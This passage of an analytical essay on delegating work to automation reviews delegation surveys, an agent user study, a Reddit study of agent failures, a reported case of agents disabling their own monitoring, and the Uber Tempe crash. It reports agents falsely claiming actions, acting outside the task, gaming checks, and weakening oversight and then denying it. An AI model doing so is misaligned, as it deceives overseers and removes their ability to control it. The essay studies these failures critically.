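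Researchers use novices because experts are scarce and expensive. To find out how much the use of novices affects results, the NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check the findings. This is a sensible compromise, but novices can't show what happens when automation disrupts habits built over twenty years.

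Failures are the hardest part of an experiment to make realistic. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours and each participant uses it for two hours, an experimenter would need 5,000 participants, on average, to see one natural failure. Experimenters therefore plant failures, often several in a session, and participants soon learn to expect them. As a result, participants probably recover better than a crew whose automation has worked perfectly for years.

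Results can also differ between tasks that look alike. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found unsuitable levels of workload, while others found about the same workload as ordinary driving. If results differ even for one kind of car, designers should be wary of applying an average from many machines to a new one.

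The machines used in these experiments soon become outdated. Inception v3 got 23 of the 100 images wrong, and the best possible division of work with people would have corrected about 13 of those errors. An AI that got only one image wrong would leave people at most one error to correct, and they would have to find it among 99 correct answers. The gain from dividing the work shrinks as the machine improves, unless people have information that it lacks.

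## Surveys, user reports and accidents in deployed systems

In most of those experiments, the researchers chose the tasks. In ordinary life, people also decide which tasks to hand over, and the machine's ability is only one of the things they consider.

### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each participant saw one randomly chosen scenario from every area and rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

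| Area | Average | Wanted none of the task automated | Wanted all of it automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

The average answer for personal finance is almost the same as for the whole survey, but more answers fall at both extremes. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this disagreement.

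The researchers argue that "how much automation" combines several choices. *Execution* is how much of the task the AI performs, *collaboration* is how far the person stays involved, *leadership* is how much the AI directs the work, and *authority* is whether important actions still need the person's approval. The ratings give some support for separating these choices. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want more of the task automated. After adjusting for other factors, however, the researchers detected no link between how much collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted automated. For example, someone may want an agent to do nearly all the work of booking a trip and still want to take part.

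The evidence about authority is thinner because the survey had no rating question on it, so it comes from written answers about how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or advice, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the work, and 25.6% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers describe a preference for this kind of bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many people may have taken that right for granted, since the survey didn't ask about it.

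Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 more points of desired automation. Privacy concern varied considerably between areas but had no additional predictive value after the adjustment. People gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the survey can't show whether trust makes them want automation or wanting a task automated leads them to trust the agent.

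People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation. Neither Fitts's list nor Price's chart includes this concern, which a better machine would not remove.

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, with four options ranging from no AI to full automation. The most popular option was for the person to lead and the AI to assist. Trust in the machine's ability had the strongest correlation with the preferred degree of delegation, at 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. Lubars and Tan drew on Castelfranchi and Falcone's view of delegation as a bet and expected risk to matter too, but its correlations were weak and were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

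On average, raters did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. This is not very surprising, because only about five people rated each task, they seldom agreed, and at least three of them would have had to choose full automation for the average to reach that level. The two surveys also can't show whether people have become more eager to delegate. Full automation in 2019 meant that the person had no involvement, whereas someone in 2026 could ask the AI to do the entire task and still expect to approve the result.

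### Delegation regret

People in both surveys judged imagined situations. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) instead gave 20 computer science students OpenClaw, a working agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it for five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
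|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without letting them confirm it. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning the user regrets that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if it did the work well.

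The email doesn't quite fit that definition, because sending it was part of the task. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought that something should have stopped it. In delegation theory, this is literal help. The students seem to have wanted to hand over the sending but keep the final decision, and perhaps realized this only after the email had gone. Some of their regret may also have been about the writing, since the email received the lowest score for success. The schedule is a better example, because eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file they hadn't asked for, which is a small case of over-help.

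Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. They point to the graded assignment, which had the highest stakes but the least demand for approval. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student would have submitted it. None of the five tasks combined high stakes with an agent that acted alone. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that every student did the tasks in the same order.

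The study still shows that the same people, using the same agent within an hour, wanted very different amounts of control over it depending on the task. But their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed did not differ significantly between tasks. For the email, they apparently wanted one chance to say no, which is much less work than watching the agent throughout.

### What users report going wrong

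For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents and language models, to find out how delegation fails outside the laboratory. They looked for cases in which an agent departed from how the user expected it to carry out a task, and excluded those in which it was simply unable to solve a problem. They developed categories of failure by reading posts and using a language model to generate more categories, then used the model to classify the whole collection. This identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

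| Group of failures | Share | Most common or only category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Acting on work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
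| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing data beyond the session (2.5%) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check but missing its purpose (1.9%) |

Several of the 23 categories resemble Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help as the client experiences them. An agent that stops early gives sub-help. One that departs from the agreed plan may be attempting critical help, and one that does work outside the task may be attempting over-help. But a user who finds unexpected changes in a file often can't tell whether the agent was trying to be useful or had lost track of the request.

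The levels of help do not cover false reports. In one account, an agent said it had updated 15 files when it had missed one. A user who relies on the agent to check its own work will not discover the omission until something breaks.

The percentages are shares of complaints, not failure rates. About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but this doesn't measure how often delegated tasks fail, because few people post when an agent does what they expected. In a test against human judgement, the classifier also missed about a third of the failures. The share of adherence failures fell from about 31% to 21% over 18 months, which could mean that agents had become better at following instructions. It could also mean that other complaints grew faster, since the shares must add up to 100%.

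Mittal and colleagues used Reddit only to identify the range of failures, and surveyed 73 experienced users about how common they were. Each person read scenarios for five categories of failure and said whether anything similar had happened to them. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to their opinion against the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. Across the categories, the share of users who had seen a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often it appeared on Reddit. The posts are therefore a poor guide to what users commonly meet for anyone deciding which failures to fix first.

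The survey doesn't give a failure rate either. A user who has delegated 2,000 tasks and seen a failure once counts the same as one who sees it every morning. Respondents could also report only failures they noticed, and they expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing). The survey may well therefore undercount the failures that users most need to know about.

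Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, possibly because they had learned how to deal with it or had met mild versions. Their most common long-term remedy was to rewrite their instructions. Others restricted the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. One participant now reads the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary, which uses up some of the time delegation was supposed to save.

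In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

These cases are better described as misread open delegation than as over-help, because the agents removed a safeguard that OpenAI wanted. They treated the monitoring as something their instructions left to their discretion, though OpenAI had not entitled them to change it. A misreading doesn't explain why they then denied the action, since an agent that believed it had permission would have no obvious reason to deny using it. The denial might have been concealment, or an ordinary false report of the kind Reddit users describe.

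The agents weakened the monitoring, which also increased their autonomy without OpenAI's agreement. A rule that agents must have no way to alter the monitoring would help whichever explanation is right.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people out

Monitoring by software matters more if people are getting worse at monitoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centrally argues that supervising agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to software that can take hundreds of steps while its user looks at something else. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and two other colleagues, 2025) took a harder line, arguing that the risks to people grow with the control that users give up. The later paper accepts that companies will deploy agents, and argues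 that they should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

This position paper presents no new data, so its case depends on the studies it cites and the inferences it draws from them. Its best-supported claim is that overseers take shortcuts. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites reports of *approval fatigue*, in which users who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) make the related point in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow because agents work fast and across many systems.

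The evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Some of it comes from older kinds of automation, and some from people using AI for other purposes. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different job from supervising an agent, and a brain that does less during an easy task may do more when the task becomes hard. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test overseers before and after months of work with agents, and compare them with people who did the same work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these effects differ between settings.

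They also describe a feedback loop that could affect how agents are trained. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans an agent proposes are bad. An alert overseer catches eight of them and approves 92 plans. A tired overseer catches four and approves 96. The approval rate has gone up although the agent is no better, and the tired overseer has approved three times as many bad plans. A developer who trains the agent on approvals may reward whatever made the overseer less careful, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

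The loop is arithmetically possible, but nobody has shown that it occurs, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Its strength depends on how much weight developers give to approvals and whether they compare those approvals with an independent measure of the agent's work.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, since the users in Mittal and colleagues' survey had already begun to restrict permissions and inspect changes. It is unclear whether they will keep doing so after a year without a serious failure.

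The students who used OpenClaw wanted more chances to approve its actions, but approval fatigue suggests that they would soon stop using them well. Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They also propose that overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do some of the work without AI.

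Mitchell and colleagues' most useful suggestion for researchers is to plant known errors, or *canaries*, in an agent's output. If a company plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30, it has measured a detection rate of 60%. Complaints on Reddit can't provide such a figure, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Reviewers may learn to expect the planted errors, as participants in experiments learn to expect planted failures. They also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff.

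### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, and an employee, whom investigators call the operator, sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had divided the work as follows:

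- *Detecting hazards.* The software tracked objects and predicted their paths. The operator also had to watch the road and the system.
- *Ordinary braking.* The software did this, along with all other driving on the mapped route.
- *Emergency braking.* If the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, its design did not allow it to brake hard just to soften the impact. It relied on the operator to take over.
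- *Checking the operator.* Uber could review video from a camera that faced the driver's seat, but rarely did.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were inactive while Uber's system drove. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that its system and Volvo's were incompatible at the time. Uber had used two people in each test car until less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

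The timeline below combines the NTSB's findings with *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg. It went on to classify her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 | The software planned to steer around her, as if she were standing still |
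| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent and beyond its braking limits |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| About 0.2 | The system alerted her that the car was slowing |
| 0.02 | She began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for the operator to react. By then she was already looking at the road, and a second had passed since the software determined that it could not avoid the crash. In practice, if the software misjudged a hazard, she had to notice it on her own.

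Braking can make an unavoidable crash less severe. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 70 feet from Herzberg. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage and had then slowed the car at 0.7 *g*, which is hard braking on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy. This is a rough estimate, and she might still have died, but it shows how much depended on emergency braking, which Uber had left to a person with about a second to act.

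*Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. A car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there is also dangerous. But the decision followed the leftover strategy in its worst form. It gave the emergency to the person because the machine handled it badly, without evidence that a person could handle it in the time available.

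The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. According to an early NTSB report, she told investigators that she had been watching the system's interface and using neither of her phones. Phone records later showed that she had been streaming a television programme. The NTSB also listed contributing factors: Uber assessed risk poorly, supervised its operators weakly and lacked measures against complacency; Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk; and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

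The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If such distraction is typical, a company that depends on an operator's attention should expect occasional lapses. She was also in a form of the double bind, because the software had authority over the driving while she had to answer for its mistakes.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a safeguard. Both conclusions are plausible, but the second is a judgement about this system and was not tested by comparing cars with one operator and cars with two. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's own safety systems available again.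 It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew how the old software had failed in this case, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would respond to other pedestrians who do something unexpected.

The investigation shows that this division of work could fail, and how one safeguard after another failed within six seconds. It can't show how often operators looked away without harm, or how much each change reduced the risk. Estimating these would require the distance driven with one operator and with two, and a record of what operators did on ordinary trips. Uber's cameras could have supplied much of that record if the company had regularly watched the video.
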